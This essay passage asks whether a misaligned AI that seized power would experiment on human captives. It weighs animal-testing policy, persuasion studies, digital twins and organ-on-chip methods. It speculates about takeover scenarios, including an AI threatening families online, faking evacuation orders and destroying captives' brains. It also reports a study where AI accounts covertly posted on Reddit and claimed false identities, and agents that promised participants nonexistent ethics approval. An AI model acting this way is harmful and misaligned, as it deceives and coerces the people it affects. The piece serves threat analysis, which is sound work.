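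In many other experiments, suffering neither helps nor spoils the result. In the lethal-dose test, for example, which finds the dose of a substance that kills half the animals, the experimenter needs only to count the dead. In 2023 researchers in the EU and Norway classed 61 per cent of the rodents in such tests as having suffered severely. An indifferent AI would have no reason to prevent this suffering, so it would leave out pain relief to save even a little time or material. Its captives would probably be worst off in experiments like these and in those about pain or fear.

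### The retreat from animal testing

Governments have begun to move away from animal tests. In late 2022 the US Congress passed the FDA Modernization Act 2.0, which lets companies support an application for human trials with tests on cells or with computer models. The act did not ban animal tests, according to *Congress, FDA advance policies to phase out animal testing*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

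In April 2025 the FDA published a roadmap for making animal studies "the exception rather than the norm" in safety testing within three to five years, starting with monoclonal antibodies. These are drugs made from proteins that each attach to one particular target. In December the FDA proposed letting companies usually skip the six-month monkey studies it had expected for many of these drugs, if they had done a three-month study and assessed the remaining risks in other ways.

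The British government published its own strategy in November 2025. The strategy sets deadlines for replacing particular tests, such as the end of 2026 for tests of whether chemicals irritate skin and eyes. It also aims to cut tests of human medicines on dogs and monkeys by at least 35 per cent by 2030. Academics call the targets unrealistic and arbitrary in Times Higher Education's *Rapid reduction in animal tests ‘push too hard’, scientists warn*.

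In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency renewed a promise to phase out tests on mammals by 2035, according to *EPA* (2026), a progress report by the Physicians Committee, which campaigns for the change. The agency had first set that deadline in 2019 and later dropped it. In March the FDA proposed general criteria for accepting new methods. In June the European Commission made more than 30 recommendations in its *Roadmap towards phasing out animal testing for chemical safety assessments* (2026) and conceded that progress had been too slow.

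The American and EU roadmaps cover only safety testing, whereas 54 per cent of British experiments in 2025 were basic research into how living things work. Even in safety testing, some animal tests have no accepted substitute. The FDA's *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026), a report on the first year of its plan, lists tests for harm to developing embryos and harm from long exposure among them. British experiments on dogs rose by 9 per cent in 2025, and those on monkeys by 15 per cent. Experts interviewed for The Pharmaceutical Journal's *The long road to replacing animals in pharmaceutical research* warn that scientists may never be able to stop using animals completely.

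The move away from animal experiments is not worldwide. South Korea's use of laboratory animals almost doubled, from 2.5 million in 2015 to 4.9 million in 2021, according to *Use of laboratory animals and issues regarding the procurement of animals*.

### Which reasons would move an indifferent AI

Governments and companies have moral, economic and scientific reasons to stop using animals, and usually give them together. When the FDA announced its plan, it promised safer drugs, less animal experimentation, lower research costs and, eventually, lower prices.

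Moral pressure has clearly had some effect on its own, though an indifferent AI would not feel that pressure. Britain banned testing cosmetics on animals in 1998, long before scientists could replace every test. British researchers who want to use cats, dogs, horses or monkeys must show that no other species would work, because people care more about those animals.

Saving resources would matter to a misaligned AI, but the price of animals is a small part of the cost of developing a drug. The FDA reports that a typical monoclonal antibody programme uses 144 monkeys, which can cost up to $50,000 each. At that price, the monkeys cost $7.2 million, or about 1 per cent of the programme's $650–750 million total. Companies probably gain more from saving months of work and abandoning bad drugs sooner. An AI that held captives would likewise lose more by waiting for their bodies to respond than by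 feeding them.

Animal tests also predict human results poorly in some fields. More than 90 per cent of the drugs that look safe in animals never win FDA approval, mostly because they turn out to be unsafe or ineffective in people. That figure leaves out the dangerous drugs that animal tests stopped, so it does not show that the tests are useless. But some failures have been disastrous. Before a 2006 trial of an antibody called TGN1412, researchers gave monkeys up to 500 times the planned human dose and saw no harm. Six healthy volunteers then received it, and within minutes their immune systems began a reaction that made several organs fail. The antibody's target works differently in monkeys and humans.

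After the trial, scientists developed tests that use human blood and immune cells to detect such reactions. An indifferent AI might instead see the monkey tests' failure to predict the reaction as a reason to experiment on people, since six people had revealed it in a day. Human scientists use human cells and small, cautious trials partly because they are not allowed to poison prisoners. An AI without that constraint could accept both practical reasons for ending animal research and still experiment on people.

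European figures suggest that good substitutes reduce animal use. Between 2018 and 2023, animal use fell by 85 per cent in safety tests for food and animal feed and by 30 per cent in tests for skin irritation, two areas where regulators had accepted alternatives. Over the same period it rose by 44 per cent in tests for harm to reproduction, which are much harder to replace. Efficiency was not the only reason for the falls, because European law requires scientists to use an accepted alternative when there is one. Even so, laboratories do not always switch, as the French mice show.

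Concern for animals also helped create the substitutes. The EU has spent almost €1.5 billion on alternatives over two decades, and Britain has had a national centre for the 3Rs for about as long. An AI that took over now would inherit those alternatives. Whether it developed them further would depend on how many questions it still had, and on whether inventing a new method took less effort than experimenting on the people it held.

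### Would a weaker superintelligence use more living bodies?

If better methods reduce the use of living bodies, a very capable AI might have little use for captives. One writer argued in 2026 that a misaligned superintelligence that defeats humanity will probably cause more suffering the less capable it is when it turns against people. The writer's reasons are that a weaker one would take longer to win the war and would have to use people where a stronger one could build what it needed from scratch.

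The writer compares this to factory farming. People raise animals for meat and leather because they have no other way to make these products as cheaply, but a much more advanced civilisation could make them without animals. A weak superintelligence might similarly need people as workers or to help it predict human behaviour. If training had left it with a distorted desire for something like human company, it would have to use real people, whereas a stronger one could design a substitute. The most dangerous AI would therefore be one strong enough to take power but not strong enough to replace the people it needed.

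The argument applies only if the AI wins. A weaker AI is more likely to fail, and a failed attempt might frighten governments into preventing the next one. The writer accepts this and leaves open how well people would use such a warning. Someone also objected that the argument does not work for an AI that wants people to suffer. The writer replied that such an AI would eventually become strong wherever it started, so the early period would hardly affect the total suffering.

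The argument does not cover experiments at length, but it fits them well, because an AI that is still fighting people and has poor models of them has the most to learn from captives. It is unclear whether better technology would end the use of living bodies or create new uses for them.

Manufacturers used to check that an injectable drug contained nothing that causes fever by injecting it into rabbits and taking their temperature. From the 1970s, many of them switched to a test based on the blood of horseshoe crabs, which clots when it meets bacterial toxins. That spared rabbits, but companies now catch more than a million horseshoe crabs a year, according to the FDA. British and EU statistics would not count the crabs, because octopuses and their relatives are the only invertebrates that the law covers. Companies can now make the clotting protein without crabs, and in March 2026 the FDA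 made it easier to switch. This substitute, which needs no living body, took about fifty years to arrive, and European laboratories still used animals in nearly 18,000 fever tests in 2023.

Genetic engineering created a new use for animals. Once scientists could add or remove a mouse's genes, they wanted mice with thousands of different alterations. *Is the use of sentient animals in basic research justifiable?* quotes an estimate that more than 100 million were in use by 2004, though nobody had counted them. In Britain, animal procedures rose from 2001 to a peak of 4.14 million in 2015, then fell by 39 per cent over the next ten years. Breeding altered animals still makes up almost half of the total. Monoclonal antibodies also created new uses for animals. Mice produced the antibodies, and companies later tested them on monkeys.

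Agents sometimes use more bodies as they become more capable, as in factory farming. Farmers could not confine billions of chickens until they had antibiotics, cheap grain and refrigerated transport, and people learned to grow meat from cells only much later. In cases like this, new technology first makes living bodies more useful, then makes them unnecessary if a substitute becomes cheap enough.

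The writer's claim about very strong AIs is therefore plausible, but it is hard to tell which AIs would be strong enough. An AI might take over through hacking and persuasion while knowing little more biology than human scientists do. It would then control billions of people and have no good substitute for many experiments on them. If it improved quickly, that period might last months instead of decades.

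New uses also require new questions, which biologists keep finding because there are always patients to treat, products to sell and careers to advance. An indifferent AI would have no patients, so a better tool for altering people's genes might not give it any new experiments it wanted to run. An AI with a distorted interest in people would be more like the biologists, and greater ability might lead it to invent more experiments, at least until its substitutes for living people were good enough.

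The writer concludes that if alignment fails, it would be better for it to fail later, with a more capable system. This is reasonable if people lose either way. But a more capable system is also more likely to win, as the writer acknowledges, so the delay would only help if people used the time to make failure less likely, or if a quick death for everyone is better than a longer war that some might survive.

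The writer adds that the engineered substitutes might also be able to suffer. An AI that built something like a human to study might include whatever makes humans feel pain, either because the experiment required it or because the AI did not check. The AI could make as many substitutes as it wanted without having to feed and guard prisoners, so there might be far more of them than there would have been captives.

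## Studying human psychology without captives

An AI could learn how people think through the devices they already use, without locking anyone up or building a substitute for people. Most people spend hours a day on devices that record what they read, write and buy. Whoever controls those devices can run experiments by showing different things to different users and comparing what they do. Linnet Taylor argues in Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* that companies now do this constantly, without the checks that bind medical researchers. Her examples include payment systems tried out in refugee camps, and families who live rent-free in return for taking part in a permanent marketing experiment. Refugees may have little choice about taking part. Most people in such tests could stop using the product, but often nobody has asked for their consent.

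### Experiments on people who can leave

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feed, its main page of friends' posts, for some of its users. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports this experiment, which tested whether emotions spread through written posts alone. The software hid some posts containing positive words from one group of users and some posts containing negative words from another, each with a 10 to 90 per cent chance that depended on the user's ID number. Two control groups lost a similar share of posts chosen at random. The software then counted the emotional words in users' own posts.

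The Facebook experiment covered 689,003 people. Those who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word per thousand, and slightly more negative words. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. None of these differences exceeded 0.02 standard deviations, and counting words is a crude way to measure mood. But by the sample-size formula for comparing two groups, detecting an effect that small takes about 39,000 people per group, and the experiment had about 155,000 in each. To detect the same effect in captives, an AI would have to imprison nearly 80,000 people, and imprisonment would affect their mood far more than the posts would.

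The researchers treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. But the journal's editor, Verma, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that the practices may have been "not fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent", although Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow those principles.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich went further and used AI to argue with strangers on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. According to the team's summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), AI models drafted 16 replies to each post, another model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and an account that did not disclose its use of AI posted the winner after a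 random delay.

The team assigned each post at random to one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies used only the post. Personalised replies also drew on the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. The remaining replies came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas.

Personalised replies won a delta 18 per cent of the time, generic replies 17 per cent, the trained model's replies 9 per cent and ordinary human comments about 3 per cent. The comparison with humans is weaker than the one among the three kinds of AI reply, because nobody assigned posts at random to human or AI commenters. The team also dropped more than half of its 1,061 posts because they were later deleted, which could distort the rates if an unwelcome reply made an author more likely to delete a post. According to the team,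 no user of the forum suspected the accounts in four months.

*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments after Reddit allowed the forum's moderators to release them. The AI claimed an identity, such as a profession or nationality, in 43 per cent of them, and appealed to first-hand experience that it could not have had in 65 per cent. The experimenters had said that a researcher checked every comment for harmful or unethical content. The university gave the lead researcher a warning but defended its approval of the study (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). It also told 404 Media that the results would not be published (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). A misaligned AI running such accounts would have no supervisor to reprimand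 it and would need to worry only about getting caught.

### How persuasion works, and how long it lasts

The largest persuasion experiments have used paid volunteers. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 76,977 British adults and had 19 language models try to change their views on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

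Talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, shifted opinions 41 per cent more than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained. Models told to offer facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

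Tailoring the argument to the listener added only 0.43 points on average. The researchers did this by giving some models the participant's opinion and reasons, and by training others on personal details such as age and political party. An AI that wanted to persuade people would be among the likeliest to want detailed knowledge of their minds, but if that knowledge adds less than half a point, it would justify very little research on captives. The details in these tests were fairly superficial, though, and a superintelligence might make better use of them.

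Data from earlier conversations helped more. The researchers trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change someone's mind. The persuading AI then wrote at least 12 possible replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points for two open models and an average of 0.6 points for models that developers had already trained heavily. An AI that talks to millions of people could collect this sort of data through ordinary use.

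In 2025 it was still unclear whether such an AI would be more persuasive than people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Ordinary people recruited online shifted agreement by 4.7 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did. The best performers from a four-round persuasion tournament shifted it by 7.2 points, and elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted it by 8.3. The AI systems shifted it by about 13. The debaters reached 9.7 points after practising against the AI that beat them. None of the 275 human persuaders did better than the AI's average.

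The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it said. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people mostly could not tell them apart. An AI that can persuade people by making more claims, true or false, doesn't need a deep understanding of the person it is talking to.

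These effects fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI had also persuaded people to give more than three times as much extra money to charity as professional fundraisers did, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. An AI that wanted lasting influence would have to keep talking to people, so access to them would be more useful to it than another experiment. The participants had also agreed to chat with a stranger, and did so for a median of 14 minutes. The few people whose decisions matter most to a misaligned AI, such as its operators, might be much warier.

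### Experiments that AI systems run themselves

AI agents can already recruit volunteers, though early attempts were clumsy. In 2025 the AI Village, a project that lets several AI models work together in public, asked six models to design, run and write up an experiment on people. According to Tekofsky's *Research Robots*, they planned a study of trust in AI recommendations with 90 conditions and 126 participants. They recruited 39 people in 30 hours over two weeks, but their survey left out the experimental condition, so there was nothing to compare. Staff had to step in because the agents' plans promised participants money, confidentiality and ethics approval that did not exist.

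A more specialised system did much better in the same year. In *Closing the empirical loop*, Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues (2025) built a team of agents that chose hypotheses, planned the studies, analysed the results and wrote the papers. The agents tested visual memory and mental rotation in 288 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays volunteers for online studies. Each project took about 17 hours of processing and $114 in running costs, and the participants received about $4,500 in total, or roughly $16 each. Humans supplied the memory and rotation tests, obtained ethics approval and pressed the button that launched the study.

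The three resulting papers were competent but unexciting, and mostly reported that the expected relationships were absent. The system calculated that one of the studies needed 566 participants, but it reused the data from the original 288.

In *AUTO-PSYCH* (June 2026), Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues let agents launch the experiments as well, to test which sequences of coin flips look more random to people. The agents proposed theories in the form of computer programs, chose the pairs of sequences expected to tell them most about which theory was right, recruited 40 people, collected the answers and revised the theories. They chose the pairs by a rule close to the one followed by the information-seeking agents described earlier, although here it governed only the choice of questions.

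Each round of data collection took 25 to 48 minutes, and the system ran three rounds in each of three attempts. Every attempt produced a theory that fitted the data better than four theories from the scientific literature, though in one the margin was slight. The best new theory explained 83 per cent of the explainable variation, against about 70 per cent for the best of the four. Researchers still wrote the consent form and picked the topic. But an AI that can ask 40 volunteers a question and get the answer within an hour has little reason to keep prisoners for questions of this kind.

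### Models that stand in for people

Asking a model how people would respond is faster still. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. They had GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, answer in the role of many different Americans, and compared the simulated effects with 476 real ones. The correlation between the two was 0.85, which equalled or beat the forecasts of human judges. Many of the studies came out after GPT-4's training data ended, so it could not have learned their results by reading them.

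A correlation of 0.85 shows that GPT-4 was good at telling large effects from small ones, but not that it got their sizes right. If three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1, although every prediction is twice too large. Language models tend to exaggerate effects in this way. The error would matter little to an AI choosing the best of several messages, since it needs only the right order. It would matter if the AI were deciding whether to use persuasion or force.

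Other researchers have tried to model particular individuals. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) describes agents built from interviews of about two hours each with 1,052 people. The agents predicted the participants' answers to a large American survey 85 per cent as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

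This figure is the agent's accuracy divided by the accuracy of the person's own repeated answers, because people do not always answer a question the same way twice. In a later test of "digital twins", which are language models that imitate real individuals, the twins' accuracy was 72 per cent before this division and 88 per cent after it. This implies that people's accuracy in repeating their own answers was only about 82 per cent.

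An accuracy of 72 per cent is less impressive than it sounds. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes on people who had already answered more than 500 questions, and compared their answers with those of their digital twins. Accuracy is 1 minus the average gap between the two answers, as a share of the scale's range, so if a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.833. The researchers also measured the correlation between the twins' and people's answers to each question, which shows whether the model can tell which people will give higher answers than others.

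| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 facts such as age, income and politics | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Random answers score 0.629 on the first measure, and knowing hundreds of things about a person barely raises the score above what knowing their age and politics achieves. The correlation improves more, but 0.197 means the twins captured only about 4 per cent of the variation between people. The interview agents had a much higher correlation, partly because that study calculated it across questions for each person. Nearly everyone prefers holidays to tax audits, so a model can do well on that measure without knowing anything about the individual.

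The twins' average answers were better, but still differed from the real averages by about a third of a standard deviation. Peng and colleagues calculate that this is roughly the error expected from asking only ten people. Adding more twins would not help much, because they share the same errors. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) proposes a similar measure for language models in general: the amount of real human data that an ordinary algorithm would need to match their predictions.

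### Averages, individuals and new situations

Predicting a crowd's average behaviour is easier than predicting one person's because individual differences cancel out. Suppose 60 per cent of people would refuse some request. A model given only this figure can predict that between 57 and 63 per cent of a crowd of 1,000 will refuse, and be right about 19 times in 20. Its best guess for each person is that they will refuse, which is wrong for about 400 of them. An AI could work with the average to sway an election, but to deceive a particular engineer it would need to predict how that person behaves.

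Recent models predict how groups of people will respond fairly well. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a system, small enough to run on a laptop, that gets the direction of differences between groups right about 84 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for a statistical model based on demographic data. On unseen survey questions, about 4.5 in every 100 simulated answers would have to change to match the real distribution, compared with 5.6 when the national figure is used as the prediction.

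Predicting how people will respond to something new is harder than predicting what they think now. Li and Ji (2026) tested this in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, using a climate experiment on 59,508 people in 62 countries. Three language models simulated each participant's beliefs, support for policies and environmental action. The simulated responses were almost as close to the real ones as predictions from simple statistical models fitted to human data. But when the language models estimated how much each of 11 messages had changed people's responses, they were wrong by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, twice the error of the simple models.

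The errors were largest for people's actions. The correlation between believing in climate change and acting on it was only 0.11 among real participants, but between 0.39 and 0.75 among simulated ones, so the models overstated how closely people's actions follow their opinions. One way of prompting the models made individual answers more realistic but raised one model's error about action from 8 points to 44. All three models were small or old by current standards, so newer ones may do better. But an AI that checked its simulated people only against survey answers could be badly wrong about their behaviour without noticing.

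Two other papers found similar problems with how language models handle changes of mind. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) had people rate a statement, read three messages from r/ChangeMyView and reconsider, and had language models try to simulate them. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found systematic differences in how people and models respond to arguments, and warns against using a model's judgement in place of a person's without careful checks.

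A related dispute concerns Centaur, a language model trained further on the results of many psychology experiments. It predicts the choices people make in them, and *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) presents it as a general model of human cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that matching people's choices does not show that a system reaches them as people do. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and says it would probably fit any sufficiently regular data, even if the data did not come from people.

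A misaligned AI would not care whether its model counted as a theory of the mind, as long as the predictions were correct. But the criticism also matters for prediction, because a model that has learned which choices usually go with which situations can fail when the situation is unlike anything in its data. A model of the underlying causes has some chance of working there. The less an AI's plans resembled anything already done to people, the less it could rely on a system like Centaur, and the more it would gain from testing those plans on real people.

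### Extreme states

Volunteers will put up with many hardships, but not all. In the 1950s, psychologists at McGill University paid students to lie in a room with almost nothing to see, hear or touch, and most gave up within a few days. Six men later spent 520 days sealed in a mock spacecraft in Moscow in a study of how a crew would cope with a flight to Mars. They were carefully selected, had each other for company, knew when the experiment would end and could have left. Someone who expects to be alone for the rest of their life is in a different state, which an experimenter can't create in volunteers without taking away their freedom to leave.

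Extreme fear is hard to study in volunteers, because a volunteer who trusts an ethics committee does not believe that he is about to die. An AI could instead read accounts by soldiers, hostages and people held in solitary confinement, as well as the detailed records that many prisons keep. The accounts come only from people who survived and were willing to talk. Prisons do not choose whom to isolate at random, so isolated prisoners may have differed from others before they were isolated. A language model trained on such accounts would learn mostly what people say about terror, and its predictions would be weakest where people act differently from what they say.

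An AI that wanted to predict its opponents would rarely need to fill these gaps. Generals, ministers and engineers make decisions under stress, but they usually work with colleagues, get some sleep and have some hope of success. Records of what they did in past crises would be the best guide to their decisions.

Even to learn how people respond to threats against their families, an AI would not need prisoners. It could threaten a few thousand people online, vary the wording at random and record who gave in, much as extortionists already learn from their victims. It could also send a false evacuation order to one town and not to another. These experiments might attract attention, but kidnapping would too. Research on free people can do serious harm, and an AI indifferent to that harm would have no reason to limit itself to polite arguments about politics.

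Knowing the effects of long isolation is useful mainly to someone who intends to isolate people. An AI that had promised to keep humans alive and housed the survivors in shelters might want to know how many people to put in each one, or how much contact with others they needed to stay healthy. It could learn something by watching them for years, but it could learn faster by giving different shelters different conditions. That would be an experiment on captives, and it would be tempting because the AI would already be holding the people it needed.

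The effects of these states on the brain are even harder to study from outside. A survey or a chat log can show that a year of fear has made someone forgetful, but not which cells have changed. Brain scans of survivors show large structures and patterns of activity, and surgeons and pathologists sometimes have tissue to examine, though seldom from someone whose history they know in detail. An AI could predict or persuade people without this knowledge, but would need it to alter minds directly with a drug or an implant that made people calm or obedient. It could not test such a drug by talking to people. Whether it could develop one without captives depends on how much of the brain's response it could reproduce without a living person.

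## Studying human biology without captives

Whether an AI would need captives to develop a drug that made people calm or obedient depends on how much of a living person's biology it could reproduce by other means. Biologists have many substitutes for living people, from medical records to cadavers. In general, substitutes that are closer to a whole body are slower to use and harder to get.

Liver damage from drugs is a good test case for comparing the substitutes, because researchers have tried most of them on it. It is a leading reason why new drugs fail, according to *Integration of in vitro and in silico approaches enables prediction* (Geci, Sayin and colleagues, 2026). It often affects a few patients, with no clear relation to the dose.

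### Records and genomes

An AI would probably start with the DNA and medical histories of as many people as possible. Children inherit their parents' gene variants at random, so some comparisons between people are nearly as good as experiments. For example, people born with a faulty copy of the gene PCSK9 have unusually low cholesterol and rarely get heart disease, so drug companies developed medicines that block the protein the gene makes.

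Accidents like this cover most of the genome. Each child is born with roughly 70 new mutations, so the eight billion people alive have more than 500 billion between them. There are about nine billion ways to change a single letter of human DNA, so almost any survivable change probably exists in dozens of people. An AI could find them by taking a cheek swab from everyone, which would do little harm. But most of these people also have a working copy of the gene and have lived with the mutation since conception, so their records show little about the effects of suddenly blocking the gene at age forty.

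Genome models are meant to predict the effects of mutations from the DNA itself. One of them is Evo 2, which can both interpret DNA sequences and compose new ones. According to Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), it learned to do this from the DNA of very different kinds of organism. Its developers reported in 2025 that it could tell harmful variants of the breast cancer gene BRCA1 from harmless ones more than 90 per cent of the time. Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome, also from 2025, takes up to a million letters of DNA and predicts how active the genes in it will be in different kinds of cell.

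These models are for studying differences in DNA. A person's DNA stays almost the same when they catch an infection, swallow a poison or go hungry for a year, so a genome alone can't show what any of those would do to them.

### Cells and small tissues

Human cells in a dish respond to drugs and infections, and a robot can test thousands of compounds on them in a day. But the simplest cultures are poor models of organs. Liver cells on a flat plate quickly reduce the activity of the genes that make them liver cells, including some they need to break down drugs. Many of the most widely used cells also come from tumours, which have damaged genomes.

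Researchers get more realistic results by growing cells in three dimensions. A spheroid is a small ball of cells, often mature ones from a donor. An organoid usually starts from stem cells, which organise themselves into something like a miniature piece of an organ. *Mechanistically resolved prediction of compound hepatotoxicity using primary human liver spheroids*, a study from June 2026, found that laboratories at different sites got almost identical results from the same kind of liver spheroid, and that results varied little between donors. Some people's cells could still react very differently to particular drugs, according to the study.

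The "clinical trial in a dish" is meant to find those people. In *AI-enhanced clinical trial-in-a-dish platform for improved DILI risk classification*, researchers grew liver spheroids with blood serum from four people and treated the spheroids with three drugs. Metformin, a diabetes drug that does not harm the liver, killed no cells at normal doses. Azathioprine killed cells in the spheroids grown with one person's serum, and troglitazone did so with two people's. Both drugs are known to damage some patients' livers. Four people are too few to show that the method would pick out the right patients, but an AI could run the same test with blood from a million people without giving any of them the drug.

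### A liver on a chip

An organ-on-a-chip adds flowing fluid and several kinds of cell. The liver chip made by Emulate, a Boston company, is a piece of clear, flexible plastic with two narrow channels separated by a porous membrane. Liver cells grow on one side of the membrane, and blood vessel cells, immune cells and the cells that form scars grow on the other. For *Performance assessment and economic analysis of a human Liver-Chip for predictive toxicology* (2022), Ewart, Apostolou and colleagues tested 27 drugs on 870 of these chips without knowing which drug was which. They dosed the chips for about a week, then looked for falling production of the blood protein albumin, leakage of a liver enzyme, and visible damage.

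Seven of the harmful drugs had a chemically similar but safer relative. In every pair, the harmful drug damaged the chip at a lower multiple of its normal concentration in a patient's blood. The table compares the chip's overall accuracy with that of spheroids on the same drugs, and with that of organoids in a separate test on marketed drugs, described in *Integrated multi-omics, spatial profiling and organoid modeling drive transformative advances*.

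| Method | Drugs | Harmful drugs detected | Harmless drugs cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spheroids | 19 harmful, 3 harmless | 42% | 67% |
| Liver chip, cells from two donors | 15 harmful, 3 harmless | 80% | 100% |
| Organoids | 238 in total | 88.7% | 88.9% |

The chip's detection rate rose to 87 per cent after the researchers corrected for how much of each drug sticks to proteins in the blood. The 100 per cent figure for harmless drugs rests on only three drugs. A chip that wrongly flagged a third of all harmless drugs as harmful would still clear three in a row about 30 per cent of the time. Many of the researchers also worked for Emulate. Every harmful drug in the set had passed animal tests and reached patients. Because the study left out all the drugs that animal tests had correctly stopped, it cannot show whether chips are better than animals in general.

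The chip failed to detect that tacrine is toxic. Tacrine is more harmful to people with certain gene variants, and the researchers did not know whether their cell donors had these variants. Two other drugs were toxic to one donor's cells but not to the other's. The researchers left out the drug pemoline because it harms the liver through an immune reaction that would probably require a more complex chip.

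These methods would not make an AI certain that any one drug was safe, but they would remove most of the harmful ones. Suppose it had 1,000 compounds, 100 of which damaged the liver. With the organoids' accuracy, it would reject 89 of the harmful compounds and about 100 of the harmless ones. Of the 811 that remained, only about 11 would be harmful, or 1.4 per cent instead of 10, so an AI that needed just one safe drug could pick any of them and almost always be right.

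Regulators are still deciding how far to trust these methods. The FDA (2024) accepted a liver chip into a pilot programme for new drug-testing tools, and Emulate submitted its full evidence for the chip in September 2026, according to Medical Design & Development's *Emulate Advances Human Liver-Chip as Drug Development Tool*. In June 2026 the FDA accepted its first computer model into the programme, a digital liver that uses AI to predict drug damage. An AI would not need anyone's approval, but it would have the same reason to be cautious, because nobody has checked these tools on many drugs.

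### Donated organs and bodies

Surgeons can keep a whole donated organ working outside the body by pumping warm blood through it. In 2022 a team in Zurich reported that it had kept a human liver alive on a machine for three days and then transplanted it successfully. A liver on a machine has all its cell types and its real structure, which no organ chip has, but it has no other organs to interact with, and there are few spare livers.

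Some families donate the body of a relative who is legally dead because the brain has died. Machines keep the heart beating and the lungs working. In 2023 surgeons in New York kept a pig's kidney working in such a body for 61 days. The body still has its own blood, hormones and immune system, so researchers could see how the immune system attacked the kidney. These bodies slowly become unstable without the brain to control blood pressure, temperature and hormones. Researchers can't use them to study the brain, and most donors are old or had a serious injury.

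After a takeover, an indifferent AI that wanted a body with no mind would not have to wait for a donor. It could destroy a captive's brain or keep him permanently under anaesthetic. That would be murder or something close to it, but the captive would feel nothing during the experiment. The AI would also avoid the fear and resistance that spoiled some Nazi research.

### Predicting an intervention nobody has tried

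If a computer model of a cell were accurate, an AI could run it millions of times without growing any tissue. To test such a model, an experimenter usually changes the activity of one gene and measures how thousands of others respond. The model has to predict that response from the cell's normal state and the name of the changed gene.

Predicting the effect of changing a gene in a cell is easy if the model's training data includes the same experiment, because the model only has to reproduce the result. It is harder if the data includes changes to that gene only in other kinds of cell, and harder still if it includes no changes to that gene at all. An AI doesn't need a captive when the result is already in its data, so only the harder tests show how many experiments a model could replace.

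Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven deep learning models with some very simple rules. They used an experiment in which other scientists had increased the activity of 100 genes one at a time, and of 124 pairs of genes. They trained the models on all the single genes and half the pairs, then asked for the effects of the other pairs. The simple rule was to add up the two separate effects:

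y(A and B) = y(A) + y(B) − y(neither)

Here y is the activity of a third gene on a logarithmic scale. If y is 10 in an untreated cell, 8 when gene A is more active and 7 when gene B is more active, the rule predicts 8 + 7 − 10 = 5 when both are. All seven models made larger errors than this rule.

The rule fails whenever two genes affect each other. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 such interactions among 124,000 measurements, or about 4 per cent. The models were no better at finding them than a rule that assumes nothing changes. Experimenters learn the most from these cases, so an AI relying on a model that misses them would still have its most useful experiments left to run. Many drugs, genes and diseases could combine in unexpected ways in the human body.

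None of the deep learning models consistently beat simple methods at predicting the effect of changing a gene that had not been changed in their training data, either. A linear model trained on real experiments in another kind of cell did best. Training on millions of undisturbed cells helped only slightly, as the difference between observing cells and intervening in them would suggest.

*Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* disputes this result, attributing it to how these models are scored. Most genes barely respond to any one genetic change, so a rule that predicts no response, or the average response, scores well on a measure that counts every gene equally. On measures that gave more weight to the genes that did respond, deep learning models beat the simple rules across 14 datasets. But *Systema* found simple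 averages about as good as established methods on ten datasets, and *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reported a similar result on four in July 2026. A 2026 review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, concludes that "the jury is still out".

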